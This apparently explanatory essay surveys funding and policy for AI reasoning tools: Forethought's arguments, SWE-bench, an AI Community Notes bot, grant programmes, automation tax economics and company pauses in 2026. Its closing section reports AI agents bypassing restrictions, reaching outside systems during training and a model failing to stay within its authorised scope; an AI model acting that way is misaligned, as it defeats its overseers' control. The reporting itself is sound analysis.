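Long-range tests require models with only old knowledge, and training on data in chronological order is one way to get them. An AI company has to choose this order before it begins an expensive training run, so somebody first needs to show on small models that it does no harm. Two years later, other researchers had automated question writing, but Forethought still listed models with strict historical cut-offs as a promising investment in forecasting. This fits the guidelines fairly well, since the awkward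 preparatory work remained after researchers had done the work that promised quick results.

Finnveden is less sure about demonstrations meant to persuade powerful people. They don't have to last, because their purpose is to attract investment and attention. But a minister's opinion of AI may depend more on how clever chatbots seem to her than on any forecasting demonstration. He also accepts that short-lived projects have some value, because the people who work on them learn skills they can apply to the next model.

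### When anyone with computing power can build a tool

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to building AI reasoning tools changes as models improve. Two years earlier, models were too weak for most of these tools. Many useful ones could now run on existing models, but nobody has put in the work to build them. Once AI can do most of the design, engineering and experiments, anyone willing to pay for enough computing power will be able to build a strong tool quickly.

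Suppose ten engineers would need a year to build a fact-checker today, but from 2028 agents will be able to build an equally good one in a week. A charity that pays the engineers now lets people use the fact-checker before 2028, but after that its code will be worth almost nothing. If AI is advancing rapidly, though, people may need such tools most in the years before they become trivially cheap, and Forethought doesn't conclude that funders should wait.

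It predicts that the harder problems will be checking that a tool is accurate and getting people to trust the right one. Checking gets harder when agents can produce many tools. Suppose they produce 50 vaccine-advice tools, each of which is right 80% of the time, and the ministry tests them all on 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the winner will score about 89% on average, because it was the luckiest of 50. With 2,500 questions, the winner would score about 82%. So the ministry needs many more test questions when it has many tools to choose from, but the answers come from vaccine trials, which agents can't speed up.

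Some tools have no such answers. If developers reward a system when people find its explanations of difficult concepts helpful, it may learn to be persuasive instead of correct. Errors in one AI system could also spread to others that learn from its judgments. Forethought admits it has no clear solution.

A different worry with fact-checking is that it could come to depend more on computing power, which a propagandist can buy as easily as a newspaper can. Good fact-checkers currently depend on editorial judgment and expertise, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of.

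Forethought would therefore spend money now on work that takes calendar time however capable AI is. Researchers could collect examples of wise decisions, or record the discussions in which a team reaches its conclusions. Collecting these records is compatible with Finnveden's preference for computation, because a larger model can learn more from them, whereas a fixed procedure limits what the model can do. Some records don't need a special project, since organisations tend to keep old drafts and emails anyway. The scarcer data are probably things nobody writes down, such as why an official distrusted a forecast.

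A small nonprofit could also publish tests of other people's tools. This would cost less than building competing tools and would give large companies a reason to make their own more accurate. Forethought prefers this approach partly because the organisations with the most computing power often don't have the best incentives, and those with good incentives often can't afford it. Forethought would also try to persuade governments, AI companies and big donors to set aside computing power for reasoning tools before they need those tools.

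Forethought's advice on adoption is more debatable. It wants people to start using early versions, even mediocre ones, but also fears that they will keep trusting the first tool they get used to. It argues that some tool will have a first-mover advantage anyway, so careful builders shouldn't leave that position to others. This is a good reason to compete with a bad tool that is about to launch, but a weaker reason to hurry when nobody else is close, because a few more months of testing could then prevent the misplaced trust that Forethought fears.

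All of this depends on how soon AI can automate development. If that takes ten years, funders who stopped paying engineers in 2026 will have delayed useful tools for no benefit. Tests and records of human judgment are a safer investment because they would be useful whether automation comes early or late.

### What small groups have changed

SWE-bench is the clearest success among benchmarks made by small groups, though it helped agents rather than tools for human reasoning. Researchers at Princeton created it to test whether AI can fix real software problems reported on GitHub. OpenAI released a checked subset, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024, and leading companies reported their models' scores on it. The benchmark gave some of the world's richest companies a target, but they also had strong commercial reasons to improve at programming, so nobody knows how much earlier coding agents arrived because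 of it.

The same group built a scaffold that models soon overtook. *SWE-agent* (Yang et al., 2024) gave the model a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time, the amount that worked best, and a search command that listed only the names of matching files, because more detail confused the model. When a command produced no output, the scaffold returned a message saying that the command had run successfully. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, described this custom interface as a key building block of the system.

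About a year later, the group released *mini-swe-agent*, whose core is about 100 lines of code. It gives the model a standard command line and no special tools, and it scored more than 74% on SWE-bench Verified. Its developers say that better models had made much of the earlier work unnecessary, and that Meta and NVIDIA use the new version. They also credit the original scaffold with jump-starting the development of AI agents in 2024. If they are right, the original had a lasting effect even though most of its features became obsolete.

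ForecastBench is closer to what supporters of reasoning tools want. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that is small compared with any AI laboratory, persuaded xAI and Google DeepMind, or at least gave them a reason, to have their forecasts judged against superforecasters' on a public test. But entering a benchmark takes little effort and doesn't show that either company changed how it trains its models.

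A benchmark that large companies take seriously can also lead them to improve the wrong skill. As Dominus showed, most ForecastBench entrants would have scored better on market questions by copying the price they were given. A company that optimised for those questions might only train its model to rely more on market prices. The Institute planned new kinds of questions for autumn 2026, including some in which entrants forecast a range of outcomes. Anyone who funds a benchmark should expect to pay for revisions like these for as long as developers use it.

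### How many people should work on this

Forethought recommends that around 30% of people in the existential-risk field focus on AI applications now, and perhaps more than half later, for two main reasons. People who shape these applications can direct much more work by AI than they could do themselves. They can also work in parallel, whereas people in politics often compete for a few influential positions.

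80,000 Hours would like "something like a few hundred particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial people" to work on AI for better decisions. It considers the field immature, with few jobs and real uncertainty about which projects would help. Some might have no effect, and others could do harm. If the first few hundred people did well, they could make it easier for more people to join.

The 80,000 Hours recommendation covers tools for understanding the world and for coordination, while Forethought's also includes automated safety research, information security and screening for dangerous pathogens. If the field had 2,000 people, thirty per cent would be 600, and if half of those worked on specific dangers, 300 would be left for the tools that 80,000 Hours counts. The two recommendations could then agree on the number, although 80,000 Hours says it is less optimistic than Forethought about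 adding many more people.

The risk of swamping is a reason to start with the smaller number for new products. The hundredth person to build a general forecaster would compete with well-funded startups and every new frontier model, while one of the first to run experiments on which arguments mislead officials might have no competitors. Forethought's 30% is easier to defend if many of those people stay in their current field and help automate it. For example, a pandemic researcher who documents good examples of her own work and tests which parts AI can take over doesn't have to find a gap in the market or persuade a ministry to buy a product.

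## Programmes that fund reasoning tools and what they have produced

A few small programmes now pay specifically for AI tools that help people reason. They have produced prototypes, several continuing projects and a fact-checking bot that reached a large audience. It is much less clear whether they have improved anyone's judgment.

### The Future of Life Foundation's fellowship

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), a nonprofit that helps people start new organisations, ran a 12-week fellowship on AI for human reasoning from 14 July to 3 October 2025. The launch post, *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, describes it as a cross between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. FLF feared that leaders would misread fast changes in AI or fail to act together, and thought the fellowship "could be decisive in averting existential risk".

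Fellows were to choose a problem, draw up a roadmap and build a prototype, with advice from experts. FLF offered each of them $25,000 to $50,000 and space in a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. At the end, they could present their work to potential funders, including FLF, which was willing to keep supporting some projects or help turn them into organisations. In its job advertisement, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, FLF invited professionals, entrepreneurs and people early in their careers to apply from anywhere in the world.

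Over a full year, the stipend would be $108,000 to $217,000. Even the top rate is slightly below the $220,000 that Consensus offered a salesperson, so the fellowship probably appealed more to people who already cared about the subject than to engineers looking for the best pay.

By February 2026, several of the fellowship's projects were continuing, some with FLF's support, according to a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter. The writer, who spoke for the fellowship, was unsure whether there would be another. It is encouraging that projects outlived the 12-week programme, but FLF's continued support doesn't show that anyone uses them.

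### The first approved AI Community Note

FLF also helped pay for the bot that wrote the first AI-generated Community Note approved by volunteers on X. *World's First AI Community Note* explains how Young and a developer built it. When enough users request a note on a post, X may send the post to the bot. A search model from Perplexity gathers and summarises sources, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 drafts a note. Claude then checks that the linked page supports the draft, because language models often invent links. Final filters reject notes that respond to sarcastic posts, make only minor corrections, or claim that something didn't happen.

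That last filter deals with a problem that could affect any epistemic tool. The model too readily declared that an event had never happened after seeing only a few search results. Young's instructions to the model use the example of rumours in 2025 that Donald Trump had died. A good note says that Reuters reported Trump playing golf on 29 August and lets readers draw their own conclusion, instead of calling the rumours false.

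By Young's count, people saw the bot's notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks. He still called the bot "mediocre", and X limited how often it could post. He planned to improve it and expected to raise money for an organisation that would also promote the Community Notes algorithm to other platforms.

Other AI writers soon followed. R Street counted 93 AI notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. A small team had shown that an AI could write an acceptable note, and within a year X's own system was writing them on a far larger scale.

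The early bots may have encouraged X to build its own. Jay Baxter, an X employee whom Young thanks for support, later co-wrote the paper about X's system. But X was already interested in the idea, since it had opened Community Notes to AI writers in July 2025, before Young's bot had a note approved.

### A competition with three hard questions

In summer 2026, FLF tried a different approach and offered prizes for finished work. FLF's *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs* announced a competition for the best ways of using AI to investigate difficult questions and record the results so that others could build on them. FLF set aside about $200,000 for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000, with a deadline of 19 July. It estimated that a $50,000 winner would have a 75% chance of being offered further funded work.

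Entrants had to help people navigate three questions: whether eggs are good for people, whether the Large Hadron Collider (a particle accelerator near Geneva) could create a black hole that destroys the Earth, and where COVID-19 came from. Two well-informed people had argued over the origin of COVID-19 for more than 15 hours in a $100,000 debate. The judges decided that the virus had come from animals, but six statistical analyses of the same evidence differed by 23 orders of magnitude.

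Each of these tests something different. Nobody can grade a tool on the true origin of COVID-19, so judges have to consider whether it presents the evidence fairly. Physicists largely agree about the black holes, so the challenge is to show a non-physicist what the physicists' confidence depends on. The egg question is so vague that much of the work is deciding what to ask.

FLF's *Judging Criteria* require entries to be meaningfully better than a standard deep-research assistant or a top-end investigation with Claude Code. This demanding baseline rules out entries that merely repackage a frontier model. But the baseline is based on the products of July 2026, and a general assistant might catch up with an entry by autumn. FLF partly allows for this by also asking whether an entry will improve as models do.

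The judges assess whether a tool would help a thoughtful person reason better about a case. Researchers could test this directly by giving some readers the tool and others an ordinary deep-research report, then asking both groups which evidence matters most and what would change the conclusion. Experts could grade the answers even if they disagreed about where COVID-19 came from.

### Other funders

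The Cosmos Institute, which supports work on AI and human autonomy, funds projects on AI and truth-seeking with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group. *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* announced a second group of recipients, with computing power from the company Prime Intellect. Early prototypes from the first group include interfaces that give users finer control over AI systems and writing tools that preserve the author's own voice. Such writing tools may protect people's independence, but they don't obviously make people's beliefs more accurate.

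General grant programmes also support some of this work. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists a $50,000 grant to David Rozado, a professor building tools to measure political bias in language models. Coefficient Giving, the large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has supported the Forecasting Research Institute. A programme advertised on the grant-listing website fundsforNGOs, with a May 2026 deadline, covered forecasting systems and knowledge verification as well as longevity research and brain-computer interfaces.

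In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Several teams built tools for online deliberation, and OpenAI then set up its own team to work on public input.

| Programme | Date | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants for democratic inputs | 2023 | Ten grants of $100,000 | Ways for the public to help set rules for AI |
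| FLF's fellowship | July–October 2025 | $25,000–$50,000 per fellow | Roadmaps and prototypes for reasoning and coordination |
| Astral Codex Ten's grant to Rozado | 2025 | $50,000 | Measuring bias in language models |
| FLF's competition | Summer 2026 | About $200,000 in prizes | Reusable AI-assisted investigations |

If the fellowship had 30 fellows, their stipends came to at most $1.5 million, and everything in the table adds up to at most $2.75 million. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, which works out to about $2.75 million every two minutes.

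The comparison is a little unfair, because data centres run forecasting and fact-checking tools as well as agents. But the programmes are also small compared with what some advocates want. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggests being ready to spend far more than $100 million on computing power for AI that does strategic research, if this brings useful results three to six months earlier. That is at least 65 times the most the fellowship would pay in stipends.

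Small grants may still achieve more than they used to. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* argues that AI has made epistemic tools much cheaper to build, and that people can now make substantial products in a hackathon, which usually lasts a day or two. If so, 12 weeks of funding is more than most people need to build a prototype, and the remaining time would be better spent finding out whether the tool works and whether anyone wants it.

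### What would count as success

Prototypes, users and new organisations are the easiest results to count, but a project can have all three without improving people's judgment. Views are an even weaker measure, because a harmful note can also reach many people. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a false note that the AI writer Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote about the "No Kings" protests. A screenshot of the note spread before volunteers had finished rating it.

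A better measure for a forecasting tool is whether its users make more accurate forecasts or better decisions. But Forethought expects the best epistemic tools to have most of their effect on people who never use them. A politician who knows that software will check every speech may make fewer false claims. A funder could measure this by publicly tracking 50 randomly chosen politicians and comparing their later accuracy with that of 50 others. If the untracked politicians also became more careful because they expected to be next, the comparison would understate the benefit.

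The results of reasoning tools are harder to measure than those of some other kinds of charity, because they have no unit comparable to a donated organ or a life saved. In the same round as Rozado's grant, Astral Codex Ten funded an organ-donation project that reported more than 100 successful donations and claimed that it might save a life for as little as $2,500. These figures are the project's own, but an outsider could check them.

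### What would have happened anyway

Young doubts that his team would have built its bot without the money from FLF and its other funder, the investor Jaan Tallinn. Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X* reports that eight labelled AI accounts joined in the 80 or so days after X first allowed them, so even without Young's bot, another would probably have had a note approved within weeks.

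The bot could still have helped by covering posts that nobody else covered. X publishes the time and rating history of every note, so an evaluator could check how often another writer proposed a good note on the same post, and how much later. If the data showed that others covered 60% of the posts just as quickly, and views were spread evenly across posts, the bot would be responsible for 280,000 of its 700,000 views. That estimate might be too high, because volunteers who saw the bot's note had little reason to write their own.

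Funders could use the same data to judge how good their bots are. Among notes that had received a final verdict, R Street found that volunteers approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. The seven most prolific AI accounts all had approval rates above 86%, but two smaller ones had rates of only 31.6% and 46.2%. Because the rates vary this much, a funder would have to look up its own bot's record rather than rely on the average.

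Bot builders can also make their work easy to inspect. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* shows in detail what an AI note writer does each day. The page includes a request for donations to the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, and its fact-checking project MediaWise, because running the models is expensive. A grant for a prototype doesn't cover that cost for long.

The best way to evaluate a whole fellowship would be to compare fellows with similar people who didn't get in. FLF could choose by lottery among applicants it considered equally promising, then check on everyone a year later. But one round would be too small to settle much. Suppose 40% of fellows and 20% of the other applicants had a tool in regular use after a year. With 30 people in each group, a standard statistical test would have a 39% chance of detecting the difference. A reliable test would need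 about 82 people in each group, so several funders would have to pool their results or one would have to run several rounds.

Averages can also mislead if a programme's value depends on one outstanding project. If only one fellow in 30 built something important, the fellowship would have spent at most $1.5 million on stipends to get it, which could be good value. The best evidence would then be a close study of that project, including what its rivals were planning at the time. The funder should decide in advance what would count as an outstanding result, because at least one of 30 projects will almost always look impressive afterwards.

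Funders can build evaluation into a programme from the start, as they have in forecasting, but most reasoning tools have no comparable scoring system. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began paying five teams to forecast the same world events. It scored all of them, and after two years it kept only the team that had discovered superforecasters.

Without better evaluation, the record of these programmes justifies funding more experiments but does not show that they reduce the risks from AI. A funder considering $100 million would need stronger evidence, which small programmes can collect cheaply if they follow up unsuccessful applicants as well as winners.

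### Funders, advocates and grantees

Many of the people involved know each other or work together. Vitalik Buterin argues for AI tools over autonomous agents and, according to Young, provided much of FLF's money. Tallinn, who helped fund Young's bot directly, is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk. Young credits advice from Deger Turan, who was running Metaculus, and Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch. Austin Chen of Manifund, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit and others helped FLF with its competition. FLF hopes to use the resulting tools to decide how to spend its own money.

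This is normal for a young field and has advantages. A funder that uses a tool every week will notice faults that a distant donor would miss, and someone who has built a forecaster can give good advice about building a fact-checker. But FLF's enthusiasm is poor evidence that a health ministry would want the same product. People who share a theory about what will help may be slow to notice if it is wrong, and a grantee who hopes for another grant has little reason to report that the first grant achieved nothing.

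The most informative evidence about AI note writers has come from outside this circle. R Street showed how unevenly the bots perform, and CJR reported a serious mistake by one of the most active. R Street campaigns against European-style rules on content moderation, so it has reason to welcome a volunteer system that works, but anyone can check its figures against X's public data. A funder could let outsiders check its own projects in the same way by requiring grantees to publish usage and error data.

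## What governments and AI companies could change

Governments can use taxes, subsidies and purchases to change which AI research is most profitable. Grants of a few million dollars can't do that, though they can pay for prototypes. AI companies can redirect more computing power with one internal decision than most charities could buy.

### How profit steers inventors

Economists who study "directed technical change" ask why people invent some technologies rather than others. Their basic answer is that inventors work on what they expect to be most profitable. For example, innovation made air conditioners cheaper while energy prices were stable, then more efficient after oil prices jumped.

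Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, built this idea into a model of clean and dirty energy. In each period, every scientist chooses to work on one of the two. A successful scientist improves a machine by a fixed percentage, so progress builds on earlier work. The expected profit from clean research, relative to dirty research, is

Π_c / Π_d = (η_c / η_d) · (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) · (L_c / L_d) · (A_c / A_d)

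where η is the chance that research succeeds, p is the price of each kind of energy, L is the number of workers producing it, A is the quality of its technology, and α is the machines' share of production costs.

A more advanced technology attracts research, because improving a good machine by 10% is worth more than improving a poor one by 10%, and so does a larger market. Higher prices draw research toward the less advanced technology, whose output is scarcer and sells for more. But if customers can easily swap one kind of energy for the other, prices matter little and scientists work on whichever technology is ahead. Dirty energy starts ahead, so in the model, without intervention, nobody works on clean energy and the environment eventually collapses.

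A research subsidy can reverse this. Suppose scientists are equally likely to succeed in both fields and improve the technology they choose by 10% a year. The profit ratio is then roughly

(A_c / A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1))

where ε, the elasticity of substitution, is the percentage by which relative demand shifts when relative prices change by 1%. If α is one-third and ε is 4, the exponent is 2. In this invented example, dirty technology starts out twice as good, and the subsidy is large enough to move every scientist to clean research.

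| Years of subsidy | Clean technology | Dirty technology | Clean profit as a share of dirty profit, before subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 25% |
| 4 | 73 | 100 | 54% |
| 8 | 107 | 100 | 115% |

At first, the subsidy has to more than quadruple the profit from clean research. Scientists go back to dirty energy if the government stops the subsidy after four years, but they stay with clean research if it stops after eight, because clean research is by then more profitable even without the subsidy. If the government waited five years while dirty technology kept improving, it would need to pay the subsidy for 13 years instead of eight, and the initial subsidy would have to multiply the profit from clean research by about 11.

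Real inventors seem to behave somewhat like this. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion and co-authors studied car-industry patents across 80 countries. Companies that faced higher tax-inclusive fuel prices patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion-engine technology. Companies also tended to keep patenting the same kind of technology as before.

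Redirecting research doesn't always solve the problem. With α at one-third, a temporary subsidy is enough only if ε is at least 1.5. If ε were 1.2, scientists would still switch to clean energy permanently, but the richer economy would keep buying more dirty energy, whose output would grow by about 1.9% a year. If ε were below 1, people would need both kinds of energy together, and a temporary subsidy would have no lasting effect on research.

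Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues recommend combining a research subsidy with a carbon tax. The tax alone could redirect research, but it would have to be higher than the harm from current emissions justifies.

### Why tools and agents are a harder case

Applied to AI, the model supports subsidising reasoning tools until they are so good that companies prefer to keep improving them. However, its assumptions fit energy better than AI.

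One assumption is that progress in one technology does little for the other. A better coal furnace doesn't improve solar panels, but a better frontier model improves both forecasting tools and purchasing agents. If subsidised research improved tools by 10% a year and agents by 5%, tools in the example would take about 16 years to overtake agents, instead of eight. If it improved both equally, tools would never catch up. The economists' results still hold with some spillover, provided that clean technology can eventually grow mainly through its own advances. A government would therefore do better to subsidise work that agents can't easily use, such as tests of whether officials notice a tool's errors, than to subsidise general models.

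It is also unclear whether tools and agents are substitutes. A ministry can have an agent buy its vaccines or have officials buy them with a tool's advice. But even a very good fact-checker can't replace a coding agent. If companies that use many agents also need tools to supervise them, the two may even be complements, so that growth in one increases demand for the other.

The harm from pollution is roughly proportional to its amount, so shrinking a dirty industry makes it safer. But a single very capable agent might cause a disaster even if tools had 90% of the market. Governments can also measure carbon dioxide, whereas experts disagree about whether a deep-research assistant is a tool or an agent. A subsidy for tools would give companies a good reason to call their products tools.

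### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that the market already favours automation too much. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a human. People who know something their employer needs can demand good pay and a say in decisions. Once a machine contains that knowledge, its owner can do without them. They might still receive a share of the wealth, but they would have little power to object if the owners withdrew it. This is a trap because people who have lost their influence can't easily vote or bargain their way out.

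Brynjolfsson thinks that building machines to imitate people is tempting for reasons that have little to do with its value. A professor who asks a student to reproduce a human skill with a machine knows that the task is possible, because people already do it. A manager can easily measure the saving from automating one step of a process, whereas inventing a new service means reorganising the company. Yet most economic value since ancient times has come from new goods and services. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their jobs, they would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but they would still have lacked modern medicine.

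He adds that American taxes favour automation. He compares two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both pay corporate tax, but only the first company and its staff pay taxes on wages.

The size of this difference depends on the wage bill. If the thousand employees earn $100,000 each, the government collects perhaps $25 million to $34 million from their wages, on top of $210 million in federal corporate tax at 21%. The company without employees would generate 11–14% less tax in total. This advantage is real but not overwhelming, and the thousand people would probably pay tax on wages from other jobs.

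### Taxes on labour and software

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated how heavily the United States taxes labor and machines, after allowances.

| | Effective tax rate | Estimated best rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25.5–33.5% | 18.22% |
| Software and equipment, about 2000 | About 20% | – |
| Software and equipment, 2010s | 10% | 26.65% for capital |
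| Software and equipment, after the 2017 reform | 5% | – |

About half of the fall in the tax on software and equipment came from more generous rules that let companies deduct the cost of their investments.

The gap can lead companies to automate work that people could do at a lower real cost. Suppose a worker would do a task for no less than $70 after tax. With a 30% tax on labour, the employer has to pay $100. Software that does the task for $90 saves the employer $10, but the government loses $30 in tax. Together they are $20 worse off, and the worker loses the job.

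Moving to the best rates would raise employment by an estimated 4.02%, but it would improve welfare by only as much as a 0.38% rise in consumption. If that reform were impossible, the economists would add an automation tax of 10.15%. Companies would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%. In the example, the software saves 10%, so the worker would keep the job. Companies would still use software where it is far better than a person.

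The Washington think tank ITIF (2020) disputed the comparison of tax rates in a related report from an MIT project, and opposed raising the effective tax on machinery. The Tax Foundation objected that when the economists cite self-checkout machines as automation that displaces workers without raising productivity much, they leave out any useful work shop staff do once they no longer run the tills. The estimates also cover the tax code only up to 2020.

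Tax reform would be a poorly targeted way to promote AI tools for reasoning. A higher tax on software would make AI forecasting tools more expensive as well as agents. Lower taxes on labour would help more, because a tool needs a person to use it and an agent may not. But lower labour taxes would help tools that draft advertisements as much as tools that improve judgment.

### Using public money to favour collaboration

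In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) want governments to favour AI that makes human skills more valuable. They compare two imaginary systems for aircraft maintenance, both of which keep planes flying. The first provides instructions so detailed that anyone with a screwdriver can follow them, which leaves mechanics with no reason to become more skilled. The second gives trained mechanics a reason to improve by studying their photographs and notes, suggesting which tests to run, and creating realistic faults for practice.

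There are several proposed explanations for why companies don build more AI tools that help people reason instead of replacing them. An employer may automate a well-paid specialist's job even if this lowers productivity, because shareholders get a larger share of a smaller total. AI companies already know how to sell automation, and startups build what those companies might buy. Many AI researchers also see machines that surpass people at everything as the field's highest goal.

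Of the nine policy proposals, public purchasing may be the most useful for reasoning tools. In 2023, government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care. A government with that much buying power could create a market for AI support by paying for care from nurse practitioners who use it. A 2009 law set a precedent by rewarding American hospitals for adopting electronic health records. Adoption rose from about 10% of hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade. This shows that money can speed up adoption, though a hospital can install a records system without making better decisions.

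Before buying an AI tool, governments would need to test whether people make better decisions with it. Autor and Manyika describe CheXpert, an AI that reads chest scans more accurately than two-thirds of radiologists. When researchers gave radiologists its predictions, their diagnoses did not improve on average. The doctors often overruled the AI when it was confident and right, and trusted it when their own judgment was better. A government that tested only the AI's accuracy would have bought this system without finding out that it did not improve doctors' diagnoses.

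Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson would also fund research on how to design such collaboration, and would prefer prizes to detailed specifications so that companies compete to find the best approach. They consider American federal spending on AI research, which was close to $3 billion a year between 2022 and 2024, enough to make a difference. That is probably true for research on collaboration, which needs participants more than data centres, but the sum is far too small to compete on general models with four companies that planned to invest $725 billion in 2026.

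### One person's automation is another's augmentation

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply in *The Turing Transformation* that automating a task can help more workers than it harms. Their best example is London taxi drivers, who used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. When digital maps automated that skill, taxi drivers' wages fell, while millions of people who could drive but not navigate gained a new way to earn money.

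A simplified version of their model shows how both effects can occur. Imagine three workers, of whom only one can navigate. She earns $100 a day driving a taxi, and the others earn $60 a day elsewhere. After AI takes over navigation, all three can spend the whole day driving. Each would produce $200 worth of rides, but 40% of that is lost because separating navigation from driving is less efficient, and the AI costs 30% of what remains. That leaves $84 each, if competition passes the whole gain on to the workers. The skilled driver loses $16, the other two gain $24 each, and total pay rises from $220 to $252. If all three had been able to navigate from the start, AI would only have lowered their pay.

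Deep-research assistants automate the work of finding and summarising studies, which may be bad for junior analysts but helps an official who never had an analyst. A tax on automation could therefore fall on some of the tools that supporters of human reasoning most want, which is a strong objection to judging AI by whether it imitates people.

In a later critique, Gans complains that the definition of pro-worker AI is unclear and that nobody can reliably predict which technologies will meet it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson have mixed feelings about AI that lets less skilled people do expert work, because the experts may earn less. Gans points out that universal education has the same effect and that nobody calls it bad for workers. Before economists recommend policies, he wants them to identify a cost or benefit that the market ignores, as they did with pollution.

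Epistemic tools meet that test better than pro-worker AI in general, because one person's accurate belief about a vaccine or a candidate also benefits people who never paid for the tool. But the debate is about wages and inequality, and an agent could raise most people's pay and still be dangerous. The taxi example therefore doesn't address the fear of losing control of AI.

### What AI companies control

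AI companies could support these tools without waiting for a new tax law. Forethought would like them to reserve computing power for epistemic applications. Even a small share would be large compared with charitable funding. One per cent of the $725 billion in planned investment is $7.25 billion, more than twice annual federal spending on AI research.

Such promises need outside checks. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the next year, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received it. A pledge for epistemic tools would be even easier to evade, since a company could count ordinary web search toward it. The pledge would be more credible if the company named the projects and let outsiders see how much computing power they had used.

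Changing an assistant's default behavior costs less than buying computing power. A company could make its assistant ask for the user's own estimate before giving one, or pause at the steps where an error would matter most. Zou and colleagues recommend that developers decide at the outset whether people will give feedback before, during or after a task, and that they measure how much time the feedback takes. Otherwise a product can look efficient because nobody has counted the hours people spend correcting it.

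*Keep The Future Human* suggests a more demanding default, in which an AI assistant has a legal duty, like a lawyer's duty to a client, to put its user's interests ahead of its maker's. Flattery that led the user into a bad decision would breach that duty, though a court might struggle to tell flattery from tact.

Companies' research plans point towards more autonomy. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, although the estimate relied on ratings by its own models.

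People still supervise this work. OpenAI says people set its research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human help. Automated researchers could also work on safety or on better forecasters, as Forethought hopes. But both companies are using agents to build their next models, so a delay in making tools for human reasoning does more harm as those agents improve.

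### Aguirre's limits

Aguirre wants companies to stop before building a system that combines high autonomy, generality and capability. In *Keep The Future Human*, he considers systems with only one of these properties, such as the highly capable Go program AlphaGo, the least worrying. He would allow systems with two of them under careful management, such as a powerful general adviser that answers questions but takes no actions, which is roughly what the health ministry wants.

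He would also allow developers to connect several limited systems into a more capable one if people could monitor how the parts worked together. One part might search for trials, another might estimate hospital admissions, and ordinary software might pass the results between them. This would keep much of the usefulness of a general system, but whoever connected the parts could also remove the person who checks them.

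Enforcement would rely partly on caps on computing power, backed by security features built into chips. Computing power is easier to measure than autonomy, and a cap would limit how capable and general a model could become. But it wouldn't stop someone from adding software that turns a permitted model into an agent. Aguirre therefore also wants mathematical proofs that a system has certain properties, for example that a person can always switch it off. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but he admits that proving such properties for advanced AI is very ambitious.

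Some of Aguirre's proposed limits would hurt tool builders. He would restrict the public release of powerful models because users can remove their safeguards, but a small forecasting company can switch to open-weight models if its supplier cuts it off. Aguirre would make up for this with public or nonprofit AI development, which would have to exist before the restrictions took effect.

### The pauses of 2026

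Between July and September 2026, several companies held back some of their own work, a rare test of whether they can restrain agents without being forced to. The main pauses followed discoveries that companies' agents had bypassed restrictions and reached outside computer systems during training or tests.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the summer pauses. Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the cancelled release.

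| Company | What it held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Paused for two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Paused for several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Paused in late September until it was confident in new safeguards |
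| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope |

These were real sacrifices. OpenAI gave up a planned release while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. But the summer pauses were short, and new products followed quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after publishing its account. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run, and introduced its always-on agents, the dots, in September.

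The pauses weren't designed to favour tools for human reasoning, either. A broad halt to tool use would stop research assistants that search the web along with agents. When OpenAI released Astra, it kept one narrower limit, making the public version refuse advanced requests about hacking. Removing a dangerous ability from a product seems easier for a company than making the product less autonomous.

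Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, while OpenAI's second pause was under way. Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down.

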